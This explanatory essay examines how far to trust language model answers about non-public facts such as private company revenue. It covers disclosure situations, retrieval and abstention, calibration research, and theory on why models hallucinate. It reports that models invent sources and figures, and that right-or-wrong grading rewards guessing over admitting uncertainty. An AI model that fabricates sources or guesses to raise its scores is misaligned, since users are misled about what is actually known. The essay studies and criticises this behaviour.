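# How far to trust language model answers about facts that were never made public

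## Non-public facts and where a model's answer about them comes from

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it, and many people now ask one factual questions as they would a search engine. Some of these questions concern non-public facts, which some insiders know but no publicly available document records, such as "What was this private company's revenue last year?" A private company is one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, and in the United States it usually has no duty to publish its accounts. The company's finance department knows its revenue, but most of the people who wrote the text the model learned from did not.

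A model can still produce a figure. The figure's reliability depends on how much outsiders have been able to learn about the company and on how the model arrived at the number.

### Five situations behind one question

Rolex's annual sales are an example of a figure never disclosed. Fortune (2024) noted that Swiss watch brands do not publish their individual annual sales, and that a Rolex spokesperson declined to comment on an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley.

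Other figures reach the public only through leaks or anonymous sources. OpenAI did not publish its accounts for 2025. In June 2026, Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, described audited documents that he had seen and that he said the Financial Times had verified. He put the year's loss at about $38.5 billion. On the same day, Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*, reported a loss of $21 billion on revenue of $13 billion. The two probably define the loss differently. Spending of $34 billion less revenue of $13 billion is $21 billion, so the larger loss must include something besides ordinary spending. An outsider would need the documents to settle the point.

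Sometimes a company states a figure that outsiders cannot check against audited accounts. When the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) covered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in June 2026, the revenue figure available was the company's own "annualized" revenue. This is run-rate revenue, which scales a recent month's or quarter's revenue up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, it is well above the revenue from any past twelve months.

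When companies publish no figures, outsiders estimate them. Morgan Stanley and the consultancy LuxeConsult do this every year for Swiss watch brands, and the watch magazine Revolution reported their 2025 figure for Rolex's wholesale sales as CHF 11,002 million. Rolex therefore fits two of the situations at once, because the company discloses nothing but there is a published estimate, stated to the nearest million.

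Swatch Group's *Open letter to Morgan Stanley* (2026) provides a rare check on these estimates by comparing the bank's figures for twelve of the group's brands with the group's internal ones. Estimates of turnover were off by 24% on average, with errors from -53% for Certina to +46% for Rado, and only six of the twelve were within 20%. Swatch Group is not a neutral judge, since it was complaining about unflattering claims, and its letter gives the average error on unit sales as 39% in one place and 35% in another. But Morgan Stanley (2026) did not dispute the numbers in its reply, saying instead that the accuracy of outside analysis depends on what companies choose to disclose.

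In the last situation, a figure was private during the model's training but has since come out. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, which could then read the accounts before the public could. In September, *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a leaked copy, which put 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion. The public filing followed on October 26, and *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) called it the first detailed look at the company's finances. The $16.3 billion covers only the first half of 2026. A model whose training ended in summer 2026 could have learned nothing firmer than run rates and press reports.

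Information about Anthropic's revenue went from company statement to leak to publication in under five months, so how a figure should be described depends on when the question is asked. Publication does not guarantee accuracy. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

These situations are hard to tell apart in ordinary text. Forbes ranks America's largest private companies by revenue. The law firm Kirkland (2025), announcing its place on the list, said the data combined voluntary disclosures, regulatory filings by private companies with publicly traded debt, and estimates. When one number is copied from such a list, a reader or a model trained on the copy may have no indication of which kind it is.

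### Three routes to an answer

Parametric memory is what a model can answer from training alone, without searching. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large number of internal values, until it predicts text well. Many facts end up stored in them as a by-product, but the storage is patchy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models without search on 2,104 questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 55.8% right and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. On a separate set of questions, with a search tool, they got 77.7% and 73.2%. Because the questions differed, the gap does not measure the value of search exactly, and newer models have since replaced these. The memory test covered only facts that the models had very likely met in training, whereas for the revenue of a secretive company, the training text may contain only rumours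 and estimates.

Retrieval means fetching documents when a question is asked and answering from them. It is the only one of the three routes that can bring in a figure published last week, but it can also bring in a figure that a secondhand source got wrong. In June 2026 an aggregator site, Your AI Reference (2026), gave Anthropic's revenue for the previous year as $10 billion and credited CNBC. The leaked prospectus later put it at $4.6 billion. Perhaps someone mistook a run rate for a year's revenue. A model that fetched that page could have quoted it accurately and still been wrong by a factor of two.

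The remaining route is inference from related facts, such as headcount, prices, or a contract that a business partner has had to disclose. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* tried this by hand while the filing was still confidential. One input was a reported computing contract worth $1.25 billion a month, disclosed in a filing by SpaceX, the other party's parent. Language models reduce the effort this takes, but it is less clear how well they do it, and the evidence comes from similar tasks.

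*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for statistics that are unlikely to appear in any text but can be computed from databases, such as the average funding of non-tech companies outside the US with more than ten employees. Across three fields, a model's estimate was about as informative as five random samples from the real data, which suggests some knowledge but not a lot. The task was easier than the revenue question in one respect, because an average smooths out the oddities of single firms, while the revenue question is about one firm.

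Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, studied something closer to the case of a single company. He wrote public records for sixteen invented firms, each with a hidden private state, and put 128 questions about that state to six automated readers, four of them language models. For 56 of the questions, no reader ever gave a correct answer. All six may have missed clues in the records, so at most 56 questions were impossible to answer from them. Real firms may also leave fuller or messier public records than invented ones.

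*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Models predicted which of two AI systems would do better on a test. For systems released after their training ended, the models ordered fewer pairs correctly than for familiar systems, but more than a rule that ranks systems by release date. So models can partly infer facts that postdate their training.

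The table sets the three routes against the five situations.

| Situation | Parametric memory | Retrieval | Inference from related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never disclosed | No company figure to recall; perhaps old estimates | Evidence that the company publishes nothing, but no figure from it | A rough range |
| Leaked | The leaked number, if it came out before training ended, perhaps without its origin | News reports of the leak and who saw the documents, rarely the documents | A test of whether the number is plausible |
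| Stated by the company, unaudited | An old statement, perhaps without the word "annualized" | The company's wording and its date, but no audit | A rough conversion from run rate to yearly revenue |
| Estimated by outsiders | An estimate that may look like a fact | The estimate, its date, sometimes its method | Another estimate, no better than its inputs |
| Published since training | Nothing, or an outdated figure | The published figure | A guess that publication has made unnecessary |

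An estimate is not a disclosure, however the model produced it. A sentence that gives a number can also read the same regardless of where the number came from, unless the answer includes that information.

### Who does not know

"I don't know" can describe three different states of the world.

The company may have published its revenue, but the model lacks the figure because its training ended too early or did not store it. The remedy is to look it up. Without a search tool, a good reply would be, "I have no reliable figure from training. The company may have published accounts since then, so its latest filings are worth checking." With one, a good reply about Anthropic would be, "Anthropic reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first six months of 2026. Its prospectus also covers earlier periods."

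Sometimes only the company knows the answer, as with Rolex's sales. More searching will turn up more estimates but not the actual figure, and the user needs to be told that: "Rolex does not publish its sales. Morgan Stanley estimates they were about CHF 11 billion at wholesale in 2025. That is only a rough outside figure, because Swatch Group says the bank's estimates for some of the group's own brands were off by about half."

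Sometimes nobody knows the answer, even inside the company. In the first days of January, a company has not yet closed its books for the year just ended, and even its finance chief has only a provisional total. Next year's revenue does not exist yet. A good reply explains why there is no answer and labels any forecast as a forecast: "The company has not finished its accounts for the year, so there is no final figure yet. Based on its last published quarter, I would expect a figure between X and Y."

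A bare "I don't know" would be true in all three cases, but it would leave the user unsure whether to search, settle for an estimate or wait. Tests of models do not always distinguish these cases. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) separates "stale" questions, where events since training may have changed the answer, from "answer unknown" questions, which have no documented and commonly agreed answer. Under that definition, Rolex's sales last year and its sales next year are both "answer unknown", although Rolex already has last year's figure.

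### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its evidence. Suppose a model replies that Rolex's annual report gives sales of CHF 10.4 billion. Rolex publishes no sales figure, so the model has made up the source. Even if the figure happened to be close to the truth, the reply would be a hallucination because nothing supports it. For non-public facts, the lack of a basis matters most because it is the part of the definition an outsider can check. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes a related distinction between errors that conflict with facts about the world and errors that depart from the documents or instructions the model received.

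Abstention means declining to answer, for example by replying that Rolex does not publish its sales. Kirichenko and colleagues also count replies that express uncertainty or answer only part of the question. By their definition, the Rolex reply suggested earlier is an abstention even though it contains a number.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model gives a hundred revenue figures, each with 80% confidence, and about eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only fifty are right, it is overconfident. Calibration can only be measured across a set of answers.

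### Why nobody outside can mark the answer that day

Checking a model's answer requires knowing the correct one. For listed companies, *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025) took 197,011 revenue figures for 17,621 companies from a commercial database and scored models against them. For a private company, only the company has the correct figure. Scoring a model against the best outside estimate measures only its agreement with that estimate. A model that repeated Morgan Stanley's figure for Certina would have passed such a test while missing Swatch Group's own figure by about half.

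The June 2026 page about Anthropic in Your AI Reference, for example, gave revenue of $10 billion for the previous year and cited a Bloomberg report that the company expected $10.9 billion in the second quarter. Adding the $4.8 billion that Augment listed as reported revenue for the first quarter gives $15.7 billion for the half-year, within 4% of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic later filed. The second-quarter figure was therefore about right, but the $10 billion was more than double the later figure for that year. Each was attributed to a reputable outlet, and in June a careful reader had no accounts to check either against.

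On the day of the answer, an outsider can check only whether the source exists, whether it contains the figure, and whether the figure refers to the right period and measure. An answer can pass all these checks and still be wrong about the revenue.

The key sometimes arrives later, and then a later-disclosure test becomes possible: record a model's answers while the fact is private and score them once the company publishes. Anyone who had saved answers about Anthropic in June could have begun scoring them in October. Even then a correct answer may be luck. Al Ameen splits a reader's score into parts to deal with this:

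score = L × RA + G

L is the share of questions that the public record can answer, RA is the reader's accuracy on those questions, and G is the share of all questions that the record can't answer but the reader guesses correctly. Suppose the record can answer 50 of 100 questions. One model gets 40 of these right and abstains on the rest, so it scores 40%. A second model reads equally well but guesses on the other 50 and gets 10 right, so it scores 50%. The difference comes entirely from guessing. The effect was large in his experiment, where always giving the most common answer, without reading the records, was correct in 479 of 1,842 cases, about 26%.

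## Three views on when such an answer deserves trust

Someone who asks a model about a private company's revenue usually has to decide whether to act on the answer long before anyone can check it. Three views on how to treat such an answer have serious defenders. On the sourcing view, an answer has no value unless it leads to a published source the reader can check. On the self-knowledge view, a model's uncertainty can show which answers to trust, provided developers train and score models to express it. On the estimation view, a reasoned estimate is worth having even when nobody outside the company can check it.

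Most of the texts that defend these positions are about subjects such as encyclopedia articles or trivia questions, not chatbots and company accounts. Some of their arguments apply to non-public facts better than others.

### The sourcing view

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, an editor may add a statement only if a reliable source has already published it, "even if you are sure something is true". The editor must supply the source, which must state the information explicitly. Editors may not combine sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. An earlier wording of the policy made the threshold for inclusion "verifiability, not truth". Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, defended the strictness in a 2006 message to editors headed "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information".

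A language model is in a weaker position than an anonymous Wikipedia editor, who might at least work in the company's finance department. Let F be the claim that revenue was a certain amount, E everything the model has read that bears on F, and M the model's answer. The model has no other contact with the company. For someone who already has E and has drawn every conclusion it allows, the answer therefore changes nothing:

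P(F | E, M) = P(F | E)

The argument is sound, but most users have not read E, so the answer can inform them as a summary would. Even someone who has read all of E may have missed an inference that the model made. A defender of the sourcing view can reply that, without a citation, users who do not know what E contained cannot tell whether the answer summarises audited accounts or a rumour.

In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors barred text generated by language models from articles, with exceptions for light copyediting and translation. The rule's wording, which appears in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), includes a warning that a model asked only to polish a sentence can change its meaning so much that the cited sources no longer support it. The editors were concerned about workload as well as evidence. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated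 content* (Adair, 2026) quotes the rule's proposer, Ilyas Lebleu, on the disruption an AI agent can cause by running 24 hours a day.

Wikipedia accepts reputable newspapers as sources, but some financial analysts are stricter. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), published on September 6, seven weeks before Anthropic's public filing, draws on filings, court records, company statements and market data. Its analysts treated any number that existed "only in reporting" as unknown, and closed with a list of what they could not verify. From company statements alone, they could say only that audited 2025 revenue would fall between about $1 billion and $9 billion, the run rates Anthropic had given for the start and end of that year.

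Later events partly test the rule. The $4.6 billion in the draft prospectus fell inside AllMind's very wide range, but The Information had already come much closer in December 2025 with a figure of $4.5 billion, which the research group Epoch AI relayed. AllMind also declined to name the stock exchange, because only aggregator sites and a prediction market with about $104 of trading pointed to Nasdaq. They were right, as Nolan reported from the filing.

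But the rule also had benefits. It kept out the $10 billion that Your AI Reference had given for the same year's revenue. ION Analytics, a financial news service, printed the same figure, but the two may share an origin, so their agreement is weak support. The rule also spared AllMind's readers confusion about losses. The Information's report gave a 2025 loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gave two other figures from the draft prospectus, an operating loss of $8.06 billion and a net loss of $42 billion, most of it an accounting charge. All three could be correct, since they measure different things. Someone who had read only that Anthropic "lost $5.2 billion" would not have known which kind of loss that was.

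The sourcing view would be weakened if models' uncited answers regularly came closer to later disclosures than the best figure in print at the time. AllMind's version, at least, would also be weakened if careful press reports proved nearly as accurate as filings, because the rule would then exclude good information. The $4.5 billion figure is one such case, but showing a pattern would require many more, including the reports that turned out wrong and that people have since forgotten.

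### The self-knowledge view

Suppose you have been injured and ask a friend how long you have to file a claim. A friend who has only watched courtroom dramas should say "I don't know", while one who has just filed a case in the same court can reasonably answer. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, use this example to argue that choosing an answer and deciding whether to give it are separate tasks. People decide whether to answer by judging what they know. If a model can do the same, whether it answers is itself informative.

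Much of the evidence that models can do this goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, all at Anthropic, used two measures to test models of up to 52 billion parameters.

P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being correct. To measure it, the researchers show the model a question and the answer it gave, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability of "true". This worked poorly without examples, with most scores near 50%. It worked much better when the prompt included twenty worked examples, and showing the model several of its own alternative answers also helped.

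P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times, then added a small extra output to the model and trained it to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. If 20 of the answers were right, the target was 20/30.

Given one trivia question that the model could usually answer and one that it could not, P(IK) ranked them correctly about 86% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A version trained only on trivia reached 93% on arithmetic but only 61% on completing passages of text. Calibration was less reliable than ranking. Scores on unfamiliar tasks were mostly too low, but training on a wider mix of tasks made them too high on a set of school mathematics problems, so a user could not have corrected them with one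 fixed adjustment.

Two further findings bear on non-public facts. P(IK) rose when the prompt included relevant source material, as a signal that tracks evidence should. But accuracy fell sharply when "none of the above" replaced one of the options in multiple-choice questions, and even the largest model chose it too rarely. The right answer about Rolex's sales is similar to "none of the above", because none of the available figures comes from the company.

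A model can also have a high P(IK) without knowledge in the ordinary sense. Kadavath and colleagues credit the AI researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking for any composite number from 1 to 100. A model that picked at random would be right about three-quarters of the time.

More recent work uses such signals to decide which answers a user sees. Zong and colleagues changed only the prompt. They asked for a confidence level, set a score of 1 point for a correct answer, -1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and added a few principles about honesty. Before the change, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions about obscure facts, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the new prompt, it answered 56% of them, and 36% of its answers were wrong.

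A model can lower its error rate by refusing more questions, so the researchers made it guess at every question it had declined. With the prompt, it had withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and given 81% of those that would have been right. It was therefore more likely to decline questions it would have got wrong, though it selected them imprecisely. Ranking the answers by stated confidence and dropping the lowest worked better for this model than the full prompt, leaving 32% wrong at the same share of questions answered.

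Terven and colleagues instead tried training, using the small open-weight model Qwen3-14B. Training the model itself to abstain gave no consistent gain, but training a separate selector worked better. The selector learned from 8,000 of the model's answers which ones tended to be right, and released a new answer only if it estimated a high enough chance that the answer was right. On trivia questions, a filter based on the model's original P(True) released answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector released answers to 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. It also beat the filter on a second set of questions that it had not trained on, but it scored worse there than a system that always replied "I don't know" would have.

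That failure matters because the revenue of secretive companies is also a new kind of question for a selector trained on trivia. A larger gap is that every question in these experiments has a known answer. Zong and colleagues explicitly excluded questions that nobody could answer from the available information. The experiments show that models can often detect when they are likely to be wrong about a published fact, but not that they can distinguish a published figure they fail to recall from one the company never released.

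The self-knowledge view would fail by its own standard if a model's confident answers, when checked against facts disclosed later, were no more accurate than its hesitant ones. An earlier warning sign would be a model giving sales figures for Rolex, which doesn't publish them, as confidently as for a listed company.

### The estimation view

A supplier might be deciding whether to ship $200,000 of goods on credit to a private company. A revenue estimate of $20 million to $60 million, based on headcount and prices, may be all the supplier needs. The reply "this company does not publish its revenue" is true, but the supplier must still decide, with less information.

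Investment analysts often work in this position. PitchBook (2026), which researches private markets, named five gaps between what outsiders knew about Anthropic and what they would need to know to justify its $965 billion valuation, but still scored the company 8.2 out of 10. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) separates what OpenAI had confirmed about a stock market listing from what the press had reported, and still gives an assessment. AllMind makes a similar distinction between confirmed facts and press reports, but PitchBook continues to use the press reports.

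Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, wrote that readers could not simply take the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic at their word about profits, and offered an "educated guess" about OpenAI instead. To estimate revenue, they started from OpenAI's first month above $1 billion, in July 2025, and its year-end level of about $1.7 billion a month. Assuming steady exponential growth, they put the average between August and December at close to $1.5 billion a month, or $6 billion over four months. Readers who doubt the growth assumption can change it and redo the calculation.

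For less certain inputs, they repeatedly drew random values from a plausible range and reported the spread of the results. They estimated the gross margin at 30%, with a 90% interval from 25% to 45%, and named marketing costs as the input they trusted least. In March 2026, after comments from people familiar with the matter, they raised one cost estimate, lowered another and noted the changes at the top of the article. Their employer, Epoch AI, discloses that it has commercial relationships with both companies.

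Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) put their forecast in the title of *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, written in July for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They noted that Anthropic had not publicly disclosed any numbers, and said that their team estimated its finances "from the bottom-up" by product, price tier and type of customer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, later cited Bloomberg for third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Those figures give an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, so the forecast was right on that measure.

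The test was not very demanding, because "over $1B" covers many outcomes and "profit" has several meanings. Nolan reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, but a profit of $1.6 billion when the company excluded stock-based pay and non-cash charitable donations.

FutureSearch's *Is OpenAI Profitable?* (2026) is unusually useful because it publicly checks the company's own earlier forecast, which forecasters seldom do. In August 2024, FutureSearch had estimated the revenue and margin of OpenAI's API, the service through which developers pay to use its models in their own software. It put annualized revenue at about $500 million and expected it to keep falling, because price cuts were outpacing growth in use. A year later, OpenAI told CNBC that the API brought in roughly a third of $10 billion. That was more than six times the estimate, and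 revenue had risen instead of falling, so someone who had planned around the 2024 article would have been better off being told that the answer was unknown.

The margin estimate, by contrast, has been neither confirmed nor refuted. FutureSearch put the margin at 75% and told readers to use the analysis as their anchor point. Two years later, OpenAI has still never published a margin for the API alone, and FutureSearch calls its own numbers "simply unchecked". An estimate like that can influence decisions for years without anyone learning whether it was right. Estimates from other sources don't necessarily help, because they can differ widely. For Anthropic's gross margin in 2025, Morningstar's *Which of the 3 Giant AI IPOs Should You Buy?* gives -94%, while The Information reported 40%, though one of the two figures may be for a different year.

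The estimation view would lose support if disclosed figures fell outside analysts' 90% intervals much more often than one time in ten. The case for trusting analysts also may not extend to models. Sevilla and colleagues showed their assumptions and corrected them, and FutureSearch published its failure under its own name. A model can list assumptions when asked, but it will not issue a correction later if its estimate proves wrong. A model's estimates have no track record unless someone saves and scores them.

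### Where the views part

People in all three camps could accept a reply about Rolex that gives Morgan Stanley's estimate and warns that the company publishes no figures. They disagree when a company is so small or obscure that nobody has published an estimate. A strict follower of Wikipedia's policy would want the model to give no figure. Someone who trusts trained uncertainty would let it answer if its confidence passed a threshold. An analyst would want it to build a range from headcount and prices, and show the working. Which of them is right depends largely on four questions about how models behave.

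The three views depend to different degrees on whether models can detect that a fact is missing. The self-knowledge view requires this ability. The estimation view requires a weaker form of it, since a model that doesn't detect that a company figure is missing will present its own estimate as the actual figure. If models detect missing facts reliably, the sourcing view is somewhat weaker, because an uncited number would at least indicate that the model had some basis for it.

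A model may just repeat the most common number in its training text. Such an estimate adds nothing to the press coverage, and agreement between several models would be no more reassuring than agreement between several copies of one article. Repetition could also make a model too confident in the number. Kadavath and colleagues asked their models to judge answers by "accepted truth in the wider world", meaning what humans accept, and for a private company's revenue that may be a widely copied guess.

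People also disagree about whether a model's stated confidence is informative. Most of the results from 2022 rest on probabilities that researchers read from inside the model, whereas chatbot users usually see only words such as "approximately" or "I'm fairly sure". Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to state its confidence as a percentage, saw no major gain in early experiments and went back to the internal score. Zong and colleagues had more success with stated confidence, but on published facts. If stated confidence proves uninformative for non-public facts, users cannot tell which estimates are better, which weakens both the self-knowledge and estimation views.

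The last question is whether citations are reliable, and the sourcing view depends most on the answer. Under that view, readers should trust an answer only as far as its source, which helps little if the cited page does not contain the claim. Readers would then have to open every link, and a page that does contain the claim can still be wrong.

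## Why models guess, and what scoring can change

Whether a model admits that it doesn't know a fact depends partly on what its developers reward. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

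The researchers trace such answers to two stages of development. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, which leads it to produce false statements even if the text contains none. Developers could remove this habit in post-training, when they turn the model into an assistant, but they mostly judge the result by tests that give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) restates the argument and adds experiments.

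### Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them

A base model, meaning one that has been through pretraining only, gives a probability to every statement it might write. Kalai and colleagues use these probabilities to make the model judge statements too. Imagine a test that mixes valid statements from the training text with an equal share of plausible false ones, picked at random. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above a certain cutoff and "rejects" it otherwise. The researchers call this the Is-It-Valid test, and they proved that a model that does badly on it must also write false statements:

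err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, and m is the share of test statements that it misjudges. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements among the plausible ones, and the cutoff is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts with the total that the training text gives them. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so bad data cannot explain the model's false statements.

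The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to misjudge a statement. If the model accepts a false statement, it writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice the statement's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. If the model rejects valid statements, consider all the statements it rejects. When δ is small, the model gives them about as much total probability as the training text does. The valid ones can have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to false statements.

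We can try the formula on one person's birthday. Of the 365 possible statements, one is valid and 364 are false. A model that has learned nothing about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the correct one. The correct date makes up half of the test, so m is 1/2. The model accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

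Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave its accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions of the text, so training would push the model toward that correction. Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration. It measures how well the model's probabilities match the training text, not whether the confidence the model states to a user matches its accuracy.

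### Facts that appear once

For facts with no pattern to learn, the size of the problem depends on how often the training text repeats them. Kalai and Vempala had already shown this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but for a model that receives no questions and cannot abstain. The newer result includes both. It applies when each question has one correct answer that reveals nothing about the answers to other questions, and it holds with at least 99% probability:

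err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The singleton rate, s, is the number of singletons divided by N, where a singleton is a question that the training examples answer exactly once, not counting abstentions. In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

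The model may have memorised every birthday that appears only once in the text, but the share of such birthdays still estimates how much the text left out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose that one in five birthday statements in a large collection of text is the only one about that person's birthday. If someone kept adding similar text, about one in five of the new statements would be about a person not yet covered. A model that faces birthday questions in the same proportions will lack the answer to about a fifth of them, and if it names a date for one of those, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

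The correction terms matter unless the training text is very large. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the bound implies an error rate of at least 7.7% for a million birthday examples and at least 18% for a hundred million. The bound cannot be made much stronger, because the researchers also describe a procedure that produces a calibrated model with an error rate close to the singleton rate.

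Country capitals fit the theory. They appear so often that their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles fit less well, because authors and publishers mention each work many times, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues point out that their theory gives only a lower bound on the error rate, and that a model may also fail to store facts from its training data. They cite a later experiment by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the link between singletons and errors.

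### How far the bound reaches for facts nobody published

The theorem is about gaps in a sample, such as an obscure birthday that was printed somewhere, perhaps in an obituary, but is missing from the training text. Nobody has published Rolex's sales, so a larger sample of the same kind of text would still not contain them. In the theorem's terms, the question never receives its correct answer, and the only valid response is an abstention. Such a question cannot be a singleton and does not raise s. A model that imitated error-free text perfectly would reply that the figure is unknown.

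Some of the assumptions also hold for revenue figures. Wrong figures far outnumber the right one, as wrong dates do, and no pattern determines the exact figure. But headcount and prices can narrow the range of possible revenues, while almost nothing narrows the range for a birthday.

Two other assumptions behind the formula fail. The first is that training text contains no errors, but text about Rolex includes outside estimates, some of them presumably wrong, and a base model can repeat them. The second is that users ask questions in the same proportions as writers answer them. Many people may want to know a private company's revenue, but few publish a sentence saying that it is unknown. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when either assumption fails, but we can't use their formula to calculate by how much.

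The pressure to guess probably extends to non-public facts for a different reason. Text about companies that publish their accounts gives figures, so a base model learns to supply them. The model may be unable to tell a small company that never published accounts from one whose published accounts were missing from its training text. If so, it will supply figures for both. This argument relies on resemblance and does not follow from the theorem. It would fail for a model that had learned which companies keep their accounts private.

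The 2023 framework is even harder to apply. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that the framework does not define truth by what a statement means. A statement counts as a fact if it could appear in the kind of document the model learns from, and as a hallucination if it could not. If a model correctly deduced Rolex's sales, its answer would therefore count as a hallucination. A wrong estimate would count as a fact if newspapers kept printing it.

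Neither version makes hallucination inevitable for a finished assistant. In the birthday example, suppose that "I don't know" counts as a valid response and the model always gives it, while the training text always gives the date. The only accepted response is then "I don't know", which has a probability of 1 in the model and 0 in the text, so δ is 1. The bound becomes 1 − 2/364 − 1, which is slightly below zero and so rules nothing out. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system that also avoids hallucination. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

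A model that may abstain can thus avoid errors by departing from the statistics of its training text. Post-training already causes such departures. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less closely afterwards. Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Why finished assistants still guess is therefore a separate question, and the answer has more to do with incentives than with the bound.

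### Right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing a company's revenue correctly. On a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess scores 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model gets the best expected score by never abstaining.

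Nine of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in mid-2025 gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real users' messages on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets a 5 or 6, and one that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, so "I don't know" could score below a hallucination.

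Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI researchers released in 2024. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini did better on accuracy alone, but subtracting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5 mini ahead.

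When the researchers told GPT-5 mini that only correct answers earned credit, it abstained on just 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy without that instruction therefore didn't mean that it knew less. But with the instruction, its error rate rose to 76.7%. Whether the model guessed or abstained depended largely on the wording of the prompt.

SimpleQA was meant to avoid this problem. It records abstentions separately, and its paper suggests a penalty for wrong answers, but developers have often quoted only the accuracy. Giving models a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing, as it usually does for non-public facts. Accuracy tests seldom include questions about such facts because the examiners don't have the answers, so a model's habits on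 them probably come from training and testing on published facts.

### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The remedy is an old one from human examinations. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

Setting L = t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when p is above the threshold t. The average score is then positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

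At a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A model that is 80% sure earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. At 70% it loses an average of 0.2 points, so it should abstain, and at exactly 75% answering and abstaining score the same. A threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. Giving three-quarters of a point for abstaining and nothing for an error has the same effect as a penalty of 3, and may be easier to explain.

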